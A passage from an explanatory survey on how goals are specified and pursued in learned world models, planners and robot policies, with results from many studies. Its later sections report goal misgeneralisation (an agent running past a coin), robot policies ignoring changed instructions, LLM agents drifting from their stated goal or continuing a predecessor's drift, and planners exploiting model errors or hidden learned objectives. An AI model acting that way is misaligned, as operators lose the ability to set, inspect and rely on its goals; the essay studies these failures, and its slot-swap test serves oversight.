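| Push-T | 63.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Cube | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.4 |
| Two-Room | 82.5 | 92.7 | 83.3 |
| PointMaze | 80.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

SCALE helped on every task, though most gains were modest. With the ordinary cross-entropy method, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points.

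With the readout, an engineer could encode the goal photograph and see the crate's position and angle in the goal vector. But a readout can amplify a faint signal that has little effect on the planner's distance. It might correctly show that the goal vector has the crate on the dock, even if the planner gives the crate almost no weight.

SCALE changes the weighting directly. It requires a person to list the state variables that the distance should follow, which leaves a readable record of what should count. Hu and colleagues chose theirs by a rule of thumb, leaving out velocities and highly redundant variables. However, the same list applies to every goal, so an operator who cares about the crate's angle on Tuesday but not on Wednesday would have to retrain the system. A warehouse would also need measurements of the listed variables for its training recordings, whereas a simulator provides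 them automatically.

*SWIM* (2026) identifies a further weakness in SCALE. The distance gives equal weight to every variable the designer supplies, so irrelevant or redundant ones can distort it. *SWIM* proposes learning the weights. This may improve planning, but the record of what counts would then contain learned numbers in place of a person's explicit choice.

Other repairs measure distance in time. Bai and Xiong's Temporal-Distance JEPA, as Hu and colleagues describe it, extracts progress over time from recordings and uses it as a planning objective. Kaelbling's DG-learning also measured distance in steps. Distance in time is useful for planning because it can account for obstacles. A crate just behind a wall may be close to the dock in a straight line but many steps away.

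An estimate in steps is also easier for a person to understand than a squared difference between vectors. But it ranks differences from the goal by the effort needed to remove them, which is a poor guide to how much they matter. For example, a scene where a crate blocks a fire exit counts as only one step from safety if one push would clear the crate.

A third approach trains the encoder to support inverse dynamics, which means working out from two successive vectors which action the agent took. This favours details that the agent's actions change over details such as the pattern on the floor. PLDM, a planner from 2025, includes a training term for this. It solved 78% of Push-T problems in tests by Maes and colleagues, but they set the term's weight to zero, so the result isn't evidence about whether inverse dynamics helps. Using the term wouldn't show a reader what the goal means, and it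 could weaken details that people care about but the robot doesn't control, such as a person standing on the dock.

It would be simpler to project the vectors onto the part that describes the crate. The operator could then use any photograph of the crate on the dock, wherever the robot stood in it. Measurements by Bhosikar and colleagues suggest this would be difficult with LeWorldModel. It takes 52 of the roughly 101 active dimensions to capture 90% of the response to moving the Push-T block, and those same dimensions capture 60% of the response to moving the agent. The relevant direction also changes as the block moves. Latplan's bits presented the same problem, since nobody knew which of them described the robot.

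Hu and colleagues mention another repair, by Li and colleagues, which leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separately trained network to rank predicted outcomes. Adding this network would change which outcomes the planner pursues while the goal photograph, the encoder and the predictor stayed the same, so someone who checked only the goal would miss the change.

### Goals in words

*V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that people may find it more natural to state goals in language, but leaves this to future work. One possible design is a language head, a network that turns a sentence directly into a goal embedding. The operator would type "put the crate on the dock", and the head would produce an embedding for the planner to pursue as before.

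A head that maps a sentence to a goal embedding would make the goal easier to write, and the sentence would be as legible as a formula. But the planner would still pursue the embedding, and the reader would have no photograph to compare with the sentence. Because every goal embedding is a single point, the head would also have to fill in details the sentence doesn't specify, such as the robot's position. "Any dock" would become one point, perhaps one that matches no particular dock. "Never block the fire exit" would become a point for the planner to approach, although the instruction is to avoid something.

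A generated picture would at least let the operator check the result before the robot moves. Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with AVDC, a system that generates a video of a task from a starting image and a written goal. AVDC's frames looked realistic, but objects sometimes changed implausibly within one step, and the video did not reliably reach the exact goal state. Zhou and colleagues thought later video generators might overcome these problems.

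### Reading, editing and relying on a goal image

A goal photograph itself passes the reading test, because someone who has never programmed can see that the crate should be on the dock. To check what the encoder kept, an engineer can train a decoder like Latplan's, as Maes and colleagues did. Their decoded predictions preserved the general scene but lost details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. When they made the decoder's accuracy part of LeWorldModel's training, average Push-T success fell from 96% to 86%, so they use the decoder only for inspection. A decoded image shows which details the vector contains, but not how much each one affects the distance.

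The operator can change the goal by replacing the photograph, without retraining anything, but getting the new photograph is difficult. In the standard tests of LeWorldModel, the goal is a later frame from the same recording as the start, so it is known to be reachable and its background matches. A warehouse operator has no such frame and would have to stage the scene, edit a picture, or use an old one with different lighting and surroundings.

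An accident in the experiments by Bhosikar and colleagues suggests how serious this mismatch can be. On the Reacher task, their software redrew the goal images with the arm in exactly the same place but the checked floor pattern slightly shifted. A person would have said that both images showed the same goal, but the change moved the vector by 223 squared units, more than the 193 caused by moving the arm 23 degrees. When they used the redrawn images as goals, success fell from 56% to 27%.

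The test of reliance is the hardest to pass here too. The success rates show that the planner's behaviour often follows the photograph when the scene is simple and familiar, the goal is near and the search is good. But Bhosikar and colleagues found that changes to an image that people can't notice can make the planner pursue a different outcome.

In their Cube results, the cube was already within the permitted distance of its goal at the start of 73% of the episodes, so overall success rates on this task mean little. The planner succeeded in 39% of the other episodes, and it still failed in 19% of those where the cube started in the right place. Unlike a Gwendolen agent, LeWorldModel's planner doesn't first check whether the goal already holds. It looks for actions that reduce the remaining distance, some of which may come from the position of the arm.

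## What is lost when a goal is a reward over learned features?

A reward function can express goals that a photograph can't. It can give the same score to a crate on any dock, ignore where the robot ends up, and subtract points whenever a crate blocks the fire exit. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, says that an agent can reuse a learned world model for new tasks by redefining its goals or rewards, without relearning the dynamics from scratch. Whether this works depends on how the agent uses the reward and on its learned features, which are the numbers it uses to describe a state. If two outcomes have the same features, no reward computed from those features can favour one over the other.

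Suppose the warehouse robot can push a crate to the dock quickly, which breaks it, or gently, which leaves it intact. The operator used to ask only that crates reach the dock, but now also wants them to arrive intact.

### Dreamer 4 and its reward predictor

Dreamer agents learn a world model and then practise inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe the latest version, Dreamer 4, which they train in three phases:

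1. One network learns to compress video frames into vectors, and another learns to predict the next vectors from the agent's actions.
2. The designers add an input for the task and two small output networks. Using recordings labelled with tasks and rewards, one output learns to predict the reward and the other learns to imitate the recorded actions.
3. The agent practises in imagined sequences, and training adjusts its actions to increase the predicted reward.

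In Dreamer 4, the task input affects the predicted reward and the chosen actions, but the network design keeps it from directly affecting the predicted future. Hafner and colleagues thus separate the goal from the dynamics, much as STRIPS did. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn only from recordings and then obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

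The task input works as a goal slot only for tasks covered in training. In a reproduction of Dreamer 4, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses a vector computed from a sentence as the task input. An operator could type "deliver the crate intact", but the reward predictor learns from labelled examples which outcomes satisfy that sentence. If none of the examples shows a broken crate at the dock, it may learn to reward any crate there. To add the new goal reliably, an engineer would have to label recordings, retrain the reward predictor and have the agent practise again. The dynamics could stay the same, so Oh's claim holds, but the goal would not be editable at run time.

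Dreamer's features have a good chance of including visible damage, because they have to preserve enough detail to rebuild the video. In tests on an earlier version, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) blocked different training signals from shaping the features. The agent's performance depended mostly on the signal from rebuilding the images, and less on the signal from predicting rewards. A hairline crack could still be missing from the features, since it changes very few pixels.

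### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, a game-playing program from 2020, learns its own model without having to rebuild images. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, in Go, chess and shogi. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains how the model works. One network encodes the current state as a vector, and another predicts the next vector and reward for each possible action. A third estimates a vector's value, meaning the total future reward, and which actions look promising. MuZero uses these predictions at run time to search through sequences of actions.

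Training compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with later rewards and search results, and the suggested actions with those the search selected. It doesn't require the vector to describe the board or the screen, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values or actions.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe precisely what such a model may leave out. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, a standard calculation in reinforcement learning:

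T_π v(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ v(s′)

This is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The policy π chooses the action a, the function v assigns a value to every state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and function in those sets.

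Suppose training uses only values that depend on the crate's location. The correct model predicts that a fast push leads to a broken crate at the dock. A faulty model predicts an intact crate at the dock. Starting with an intact crate at the shelf, where there is no immediate reward, the calculation gives:

| Outcome with value 1 (all others 0) | Fast push, correct model | Fast push, faulty model | Gentle push, either model |
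|---|---|---|---|
| Crate at the dock | γ | γ | γ |
| Crate at the dock and intact | 0 | γ | γ |

The first row doesn't distinguish the models, so the faulty one is value equivalent for the original goal. With the new goal, the faulty model gives both pushes the same score, so the planner has no reason to choose the gentle one, however long it searches. MuZero's encoder could even give intact and broken crates the same vector, in which case attaching a new reward predictor to the encoder would not fix the problem.

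A value-equivalent network may still happen to retain the crate's condition. Even one that doesn't can handle some new goals. Grimm and colleagues proved that a model equivalent for several value functions is equivalent for every weighted sum of them, so a model that handles values for the dock and the shelf can also handle a mixture of the two. But those values depend only on location, so no weighted sum of them depends on whether the crate is broken. Requiring equivalence for more varied policies and value functions narrows the set of equivalent models until only the correct one remains, but then the model can no longer leave out detail, which was the reason for the approach.

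### Does MuZero achieve value equivalence?

He et al. tested how accurate MuZero's model is for the goal it was trained on. They trained 30 agents on each of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real game gave.

Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate. Errors grew over longer sequences, even when the agent acted as it usually did, and were larger for sequences it was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave poor predictions for the better policies the same agents learned later.

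He and colleagues then had the agents plan without the learned suggestions about which actions looked promising. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than planning with the real game's rules. The suggestions had been steering the search towards familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate.

All these tests kept the original reward. A new goal will often require unfamiliar actions, such as the gentle push, so MuZero's planning could fail even if its model still represents everything needed to state the goal. He and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to similar agents trained with additional objectives.

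### Turning any reward into a goal vector

Successor features let a person set a new reward at run time. In their basic form, the designer chooses features φ(s), and the agent learns ψ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature after an action. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s)·w, then the expected total reward is ψ(s, a)·w. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a new task then needs only new weights w, which the agent uses to score its actions.

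*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced a method that also learns the features. Its forward-backward agent learns from records of states and actions, without rewards. The agent has two networks, F and B, and a vector z that selects the policy it follows. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) estimates how much the agent will visit state s′ and take action a′ there after taking action a in state s, relative to how common the pair (s′, a′) is in the data.

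When someone supplies a reward function r, the agent computes its goal vector and chooses actions like this:

z_R = the average of r(s, a) B(s, a) over the recorded data

π(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z_R)·z_R

The second formula works because expected total reward is the sum, over all future states and actions, of how often each occurs times its reward. F doesn't depend on the future state, so it can come outside the sum, leaving the average of r times B. The reward therefore affects the agent's behaviour only through that average.

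For a single target, z_R is B for that target. Adding the vectors for two equally good docks directs the agent to the nearer one. Subtracting a multiple of the vector for a forbidden place directs it to keep away. Touati and Ollivier demonstrated both kinds of request in mazes and the game Ms. Pacman, but they showed example routes and did not measure success rates for these tasks.

The average also discards information. A warehouse might have millions of possible states, each with its own reward, but z_R might contain only 100 numbers. Touati and Ollivier say that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

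### How "intact" disappears

Suppose the crate in the warehouse is either at the dock or elsewhere, and either intact or broken, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent has learned only two features: a constant equal to 1, and a location feature equal to +1 at the dock and −1 elsewhere. The operator enters a reward of 1 for an intact crate at the dock.

Only one state in four has a reward, and both features equal 1 there, so the average of reward times feature is 1/4 for each. The goal vector is (1/4, 1/4), and the reward the agent acts on is 1/4 + 1/4 × location:

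| State | Reward entered | Location feature | Reward the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the dock, intact | 1 | +1 | 1/2 |
| At the dock, broken | 0 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Elsewhere, intact | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, broken | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This is called a projection, and it gives the closest match to the entered reward that these two features can express. The resulting goal no longer requires the crate to be intact. If the operator asked for a broken crate at the dock, the vector would be the same. If the operator asked for any crate at the dock, the vector would be (1/2, 1/2), which doubles every reward and so leads to the same behaviour. If the operator asked only for the crate to be intact, the vector would be (1/2, 0), and every state would have a reward of 1/2.

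A third feature, equal to +1 for an intact crate and −1 for a broken one, only partly solves the problem. The agent would use a reward of 3/4 for an intact crate at the dock, 1/4 for a broken crate at the dock and 1/4 for an intact crate elsewhere, although the original reward was 0 in the last two cases. To express "at the dock and intact" exactly, the agent needs a fourth feature, such as location multiplied by condition.

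Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove a general version of this limit. An exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer dimensions, the agent's value estimates can be wrong by any amount for some rewards. This result is compatible with Touati and Ollivier's proof that the agent acts optimally for every reward, because their proof assumes an exact representation. But *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such agents as giving near-optimal policies for any reward function, which is too strong a claim for the finite versions that people can build.

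The features determine which information survives. Touati and Ollivier expect their method to preserve broad spatial patterns and blur local details. In one maze, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal, while 75 dimensions represented the goal's location more precisely. A designer can also choose what to preserve by training B on only part of the state. For Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier used only the player's position, so the agent could accept any reward based on that position but none based on where the monsters were. The operator then at least has a readable list of the parts of the state a goal can depend on.

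### How well agents carry out new rewards

The results depend heavily on the task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which forward-backward agents performed about 80% as well as leading methods trained specifically for each task. The tasks involved simulated movement, and the agents had learned from large, varied sets of recordings.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested agents with five types of learned features on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Least squares, the usual way to compute the goal vector, minimises the average squared difference between the entered reward and the one the features can express, so it can fit the many low-reward states well and the few high-reward states badly. Their alternative, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it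 to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones, without changing the features or policies.

| Type of features | Average success, least squares | Average success, BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

With least squares, the forward-backward agent succeeded 77.5% of the time in one maze but only 1.9% of the time when it had to move two cubes. An agent that used HILP features and was trained directly to reach goals averaged 37.7%. The tasks were therefore difficult even without a reward to translate, so lost reward information doesn't explain all these failures.

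More features didn't reliably help either. In one maze, success with HILP features and least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 dimensions to 9.2% with 500. BLS raised the 500-dimension result to 79.6% by changing only the goal vector, so the larger agent could already do the task but had been given a poor vector for the goal. BLS could not recover the "intact" part of the goal in the two-feature example, because a broken crate and an intact one in the same place have identical features and so get the same reward from every vector.

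Training can also fail before anyone enters a goal. Zheng and colleagues trained a forward-backward agent in a world with three states and three actions, and it still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. They attribute these errors to F and the policy depending on each other during training. Their simpler version, which learns features for one fixed policy, scored higher on average in eight of ten groups of tasks, though often only slightly.

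Results for the same method also vary between studies. On the task of moving a single cube, Zheng and colleagues report a score of 2 for the forward-backward agent, while Tu and colleagues report 50.4% success. Each study used its own implementation and settings, so neither number reliably estimates what the method can do.

### Can someone measure the loss before deployment?

An engineer can check a reward by comparing it with its projection, the version the features can express. In the four-state example, the two differ by 1/2 in both states at the dock and match elsewhere. The projection accounts for only a third of the variance in the original reward. By listing the states with the largest errors, the engineer would see that the agent is ignoring the crate's condition.

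This check needs recorded states labelled with the correct reward. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) points out that obtaining them requires either a formula for the reward or considerable labelling work. In the warehouse, someone has to inspect the crates or write a program that detects damage, which brings back the grounding problem. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) notes that if the reward comes only from a user's reactions, the agent has to explore to discover it. Rupf and colleagues' agent could identify and pursue a new reward within a handful of episodes, but those episodes take place in the environment itself, so a robot learning this way might have to break a crate to find out that the operator objects.

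The recordings must also include the relevant failures. If every recorded crate is intact, the two original features perfectly fit the reward, which is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere. The measured error is zero, but the agent still can't use its reward to distinguish the fast push from the gentle one.

Even a known error doesn't show how badly the agent will behave. Tu and colleagues proved this limit, which assumes the agent acts optimally for the projected reward:

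lost value ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

Here ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest error in the reward for any state, and ‖ΔM‖₁ measures how differently the agent and an ideal agent distribute their time among states. ‖ΔM‖₁ is usually unknown in advance, but it can't exceed 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that limit is 20, so a reward error of 1/2 could reduce the agent's total reward by up to 10 points, which is all the reward available. If the crate stays at the dock after one push, the gentle push earns 10 points over time and the fast push earns none.

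A large error can also be harmless. If the projection halves every reward, the best actions stay the same. BLS often improved behaviour even though the least-squares vector, by definition, fits the reward with the smallest average squared error. The reward error is therefore a useful warning, but an engineer also needs to run the agent in a simulator and score its behaviour with the original reward.

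When people already know that a distinction matters, the engineer can check for it more simply, without a reward function. For example, the engineer can encode two scenes that differ only in whether the crate is broken and compare their features. If the features are identical, no goal vector can make the agent prefer the intact crate. If they differ, some goal vector can separate the scenes, but the agent may still lack a policy that acts on the difference.

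## Does the system pursue what its goal slot says?

An operator who understands at(crate, dock) in a robot's goal slot may still need a reason to expect the crate to end up at the dock. The strength of that reason depends on how the rest of the system uses the slot.

A goal-conditioned policy is a network that takes the goal as one of its inputs and outputs an action. Training adjusts the network until its actions score well, and they can score well without the goal if other inputs reveal the right action. A planner compares the predicted outcome of every candidate plan with the goal, so changing the goal changes the scores, which makes the goal slot much harder to ignore. But a planner can still choose plans that fail in the real warehouse, and learned parts around it can favour outcomes that nobody entered as goals.

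### Policies that ignore the goal

Researchers first described this problem in agents that had no goal slot. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often passed the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong outcome.

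In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues collected similar cases. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost points.

A network with a goal slot can still learn to ignore the instruction in it if each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, because the scene alone then determines the right movements.

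Tests in 2025 that extended LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, found robot policies that ignored changes to their instructions. The policies were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the target object, in both the instruction and the check for success, with another object from the same scene. In nearly all runs, the arm still carried out the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm followed almost the same trajectory. When the salad dressing was removed from the scene, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood.

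*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested π0, a widely used robot policy, after replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something." π0 still completed 43% of the tasks in LIBERO's object suite, 29% in the spatial suite and 30% in the long suite, but only 2% in the goal suite. All tasks in the goal suite start from the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

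With an add-on called Residual Affordance Steering, π0 completed 96% of the object tasks when given the same generic command, so a high score on that suite is weak evidence that a policy follows its instructions.

Newer policies have not solved the problem, and some may have the opposite fault. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested ten policies and variants on LIBERO-PRO tasks that change the positions of objects. Six of the ten succeeded in at least 96% of runs when told to pick up a bowl from the centre of the table, but on another bowl task none succeeded in more than 2%. The paper attributes this to "instruction shortcuts" that override what the robot sees, which suggests that the instruction triggers a practised movement regardless of where the bowl is.

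### Goals written as text

A language-model agent's goal is usually a passage of text at the start of its input, followed by a record of what has happened since. Anyone can read and edit the passage. But the model produces each action from the whole input, and late in a long job the goal may be a few dozen words among a hundred thousand.

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its goal while the goal text stays the same. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues measured it in simulated stock trading. They gave agents a goal in the opening instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the text got longer.

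*Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 follow-up that used the same simulation, found that newer models largely resisted this pressure. However, many drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. An agent that takes over a half-finished job could therefore have the right goal in its slot and still continue the previous agent's mistake.

### Plans that work only in the model

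A planner rejects plans whose predicted outcomes are far from the goal, so its reliability depends on those predictions. Suppose the warehouse robot learned its dynamics from recordings of careful driving, and its planner has two candidate plans:

| Plan | Predicted distance from the dock | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the crate along the aisle | 1 m | 1 m |
| Ram the crate diagonally into a rack | 0 m | 6 m |

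No recording shows a robot ramming a rack, so the model has to extrapolate, and it happens to predict that the crate will slide through to the dock. The planner therefore chooses to ram the rack. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan a "hole", because it looks best in the model but is bad in reality. When the model instead underrates a good plan, it usually does less harm, since the planner only overlooks that plan.

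They also prove a limit on the damage. Let D(u) be the true distance from the goal after plan u, and D̂(u) the predicted distance. Let û be the plan the planner chooses, u* the plan that is truly best, and g the largest difference between D̂ and D for any candidate. Then:

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The middle step holds because the planner chose û for having the lowest predicted distance. The chosen plan therefore ends at most 2g further from the goal than the best plan. In the example, g is 6 m, so the limit is 12 m, and the actual loss is 5 m. Engineers usually monitor the average error on recorded data. That error can be zero even when g is very large, because the recordings contain nothing like the diagonal push.

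Searching more plans can make this worse. If one random plan in 1,000 is a hole, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing one, and a sample of 9,000 almost certainly does. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains that optimisation can amplify model errors because it prefers the candidates with the most favourable predictions. The survey distinguishes this problem from a planner ignoring a warning. If the model reports low confidence in the diagonal push and the planner treats the forecast as certain, the planning rule is at fault.

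You et al. tested the argument by training models similar to LeWorldModel on Two-Room and Push-T. Across all runs, prediction error on held-out recordings had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with planning success, while accuracy on states that the planner's own candidates could reach had a correlation of 0.62. Three Push-T models with nearly the same prediction error succeeded 78%, 84% and 92% of the time. The experiment had only three runs per setting, and choosing models by the new measure worked no better than choosing them by their success rate.

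*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it changes what the planner samples but not how it searches. LeWorldModel's planner starts from random movements, whereas the recordings contain coordinated ones. For a four-legged robot, random commands to its eight joints produce twitching instead of walking. Skill-JEPA adds a network trained to turn random numbers into short movement sequences like those in the recordings, and the planner searches over those numbers.

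On four standard tasks, this raised average success for goals 80 steps away from 42% to 62%. The new models were no more accurate on the recordings, but they generally made smaller errors on the planner's initial candidates. On Push-T over longer distances, those errors didn't shrink but success still rose, so better predictions don't explain the whole gain.

Min and Li's group separated errors in prediction from errors in the goal measure. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, took 300 candidate plans from the same starting point and carried out every one in a simulator. They ranked the plans by latent distance to the goal, using first the predicted outcomes and then the actual ones. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the true physical error for LeWorldModel, where 1 is perfect agreement:

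| Task | Using predicted outcomes | Using actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Push-T | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Cube | Near zero | Near zero |

On Reacher, wrong predictions caused nearly all the disagreement. On Cube, even perfect predictions would not have helped, because the latent distance, which is part of the planner's effective goal, did not track the block's position. The 30 plans ranked best by predicted outcome and the 30 ranked best by actual outcome shared an average of only 2.6 to 4.1 plans, depending on the task. Two random sets of 30 would share an average of three.

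Min and colleagues also report an extreme case in which removing the training term that keeps LeWorldModel's vectors spread out lowered its prediction error about ten-thousandfold but reduced planning success on every task.

Something other than bad predictions can also cause a system to reach distant goals less often than near ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of Two-Room goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away, and concludes that this gap could be closed without improving the model. Of three versions, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions planned best over the longer distance.

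Engineers may be able to tell in advance where planning will work. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) calculates a "plannable range" from offline tests. This range correctly predicted success or failure on seven of eight further tasks. The measure is designed for comparing systems that score plans in the same way, so it doesn't show which scoring method is best.

To deal with holes, You and colleagues suggest collecting data on the missing situations or penalising plans that lead to unfamiliar states. With the penalty, the planner minimises D̂(u) + λr̂(u), where r̂ estimates how unfamiliar the outcome is and λ sets the penalty's weight. Wang and colleagues caution that explicit uncertainty estimates can be unreliable enough to impair performance. The penalty also changes what the planner pursues. If λ is large, the robot may leave the crate at the shelf to avoid an unusual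 route, and the reason would not appear in the goal slot.

### Goals outside the slot

Other learned parts can influence the choice in the same hidden way. Some planners, such as TD-MPC, simulate only a few steps and then add a learned estimate of the reward that will follow. Suppose a robot learned this estimate while delivering crates to the dock. An operator now changes the reward to favour the shelf, but nobody retrains the estimate:

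| Plan | New reward in the simulated steps | Old estimate of later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the crate to the shelf | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Take the crate to the dock | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The planner applies the new reward correctly but still chooses the dock.

A learned policy that proposes plans can have a similar effect, since the planner can choose only among the plans it considers. If every proposal leads to the dock, a planner with the shelf in its goal slot will select whichever plan ends closest to the shelf. MuZero's search depended heavily on such learned suggestions. Couso Coddou and colleagues say their network may also help by focusing the search on behaviours found in the recordings. This focus is useful if the recordings show what the operator wants, but it could make an unusual request harder to carry out.

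A world model can also absorb the goals of the people in its training data. If every recording shows a driver taking a crate to the dock, the model could predict the next image well from the crate's direction of travel, with little use of the driver's actions. It would then predict that the crate reaches the dock whatever the robot does, so changing the goal would barely affect which plan looks best.

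Min and colleagues warn that recent motion in recordings can reveal the next action, so a model may predict the usual course of events well but mispredict how the effects of different actions differ. They split prediction error into a part shared by all candidate plans and a part that varies between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the varying part improved the choice of plans more than correcting only the shared part. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks, so which error matters more depends on the system and the task.

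Some agents use a world model only during training. Dreamer, for example, practises in imagined sequences. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting policy can keep biases from this imagined experience even if it no longer uses the model.

Researchers disagree about how far values can leak into a world model. One view is that labels such as "world model" and "value function" can mislead, because training may put values and planning into any part of the system unless designers prevent it. The policy and the value estimate probably also contain some knowledge of the world. On this view, an inspector should ignore the labels and study how the designers built and trained each part.

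The opposing view is that separating the parts helps even if no one can interpret the numbers inside them. Engineers know where each part is stored, what it does and what updates it, so they can change one without changing the others. Some proponents also think a world model is unlikely to develop a hidden planner with its own aims, although they accept that the visible planner can still pursue a harmful goal.

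The experiments give each side some support. A world model can learn patterns in goal-directed behaviour in ways that distort planning, but none of these studies shows one steering events towards an aim of its own. Keeping the parts separate also let Min and colleagues replace the predictions with actual outcomes and find which part was at fault, which they could not have done with a single policy network.

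### What behaviour reveals about a model and a goal

A policy network has no separate world model to inspect, but its behaviour can reveal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch its actions can recover the environment's dynamics. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully.
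- Every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent takes a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

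|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a push moves the crate 80% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent the goal of making the crate move either more than k times in a fixed number of pushes or at most k times. The two options begin with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely option, so as k increases, it switches when k is about 80% of the number of pushes. The experimenter can then estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the true value.

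Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the dynamics with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the method needs goals with several steps, because an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next state without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

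The theorem weakens Brooks's case for doing without world models, because an agent that can pursue enough different goals must have learned the dynamics in some form. But Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show how the agent uses this knowledge, or whether the agent plans at all. It also doesn't show that the agent stores a goal separately. The experimenter supplies the goal, and the theorem assumes the agent pursues it competently. A robot policy violates that assumption if it does the same thing regardless of the instruction.

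They also compare their result with the older problems of planning, which works out behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from behaviour and a model. Their method works out a model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third. If a robot pushes a crate to the dock, someone who sees only that behaviour can't tell whether its goal was the dock and its model was right, or its goal was the shelf and its model was wrong.

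### The slot-swap test

An inspector who can edit the goal slot can test its influence directly, by changing only the slot and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. For the warehouse robot, the test could go like this:

1. Keep the starting scene, the model and the planner's random numbers the same in each pair of runs.
2. Choose a new goal that the robot can reach and that requires clearly different behaviour, such as the shelf instead of the dock.
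3. Write down what the robot should do if it follows the new goal.
4. Run the robot many times with each goal, and again with an empty or meaningless one.
5. Take the share of runs that end at the shelf when the slot contains the shelf, and subtract the share that end there when it contains the dock.

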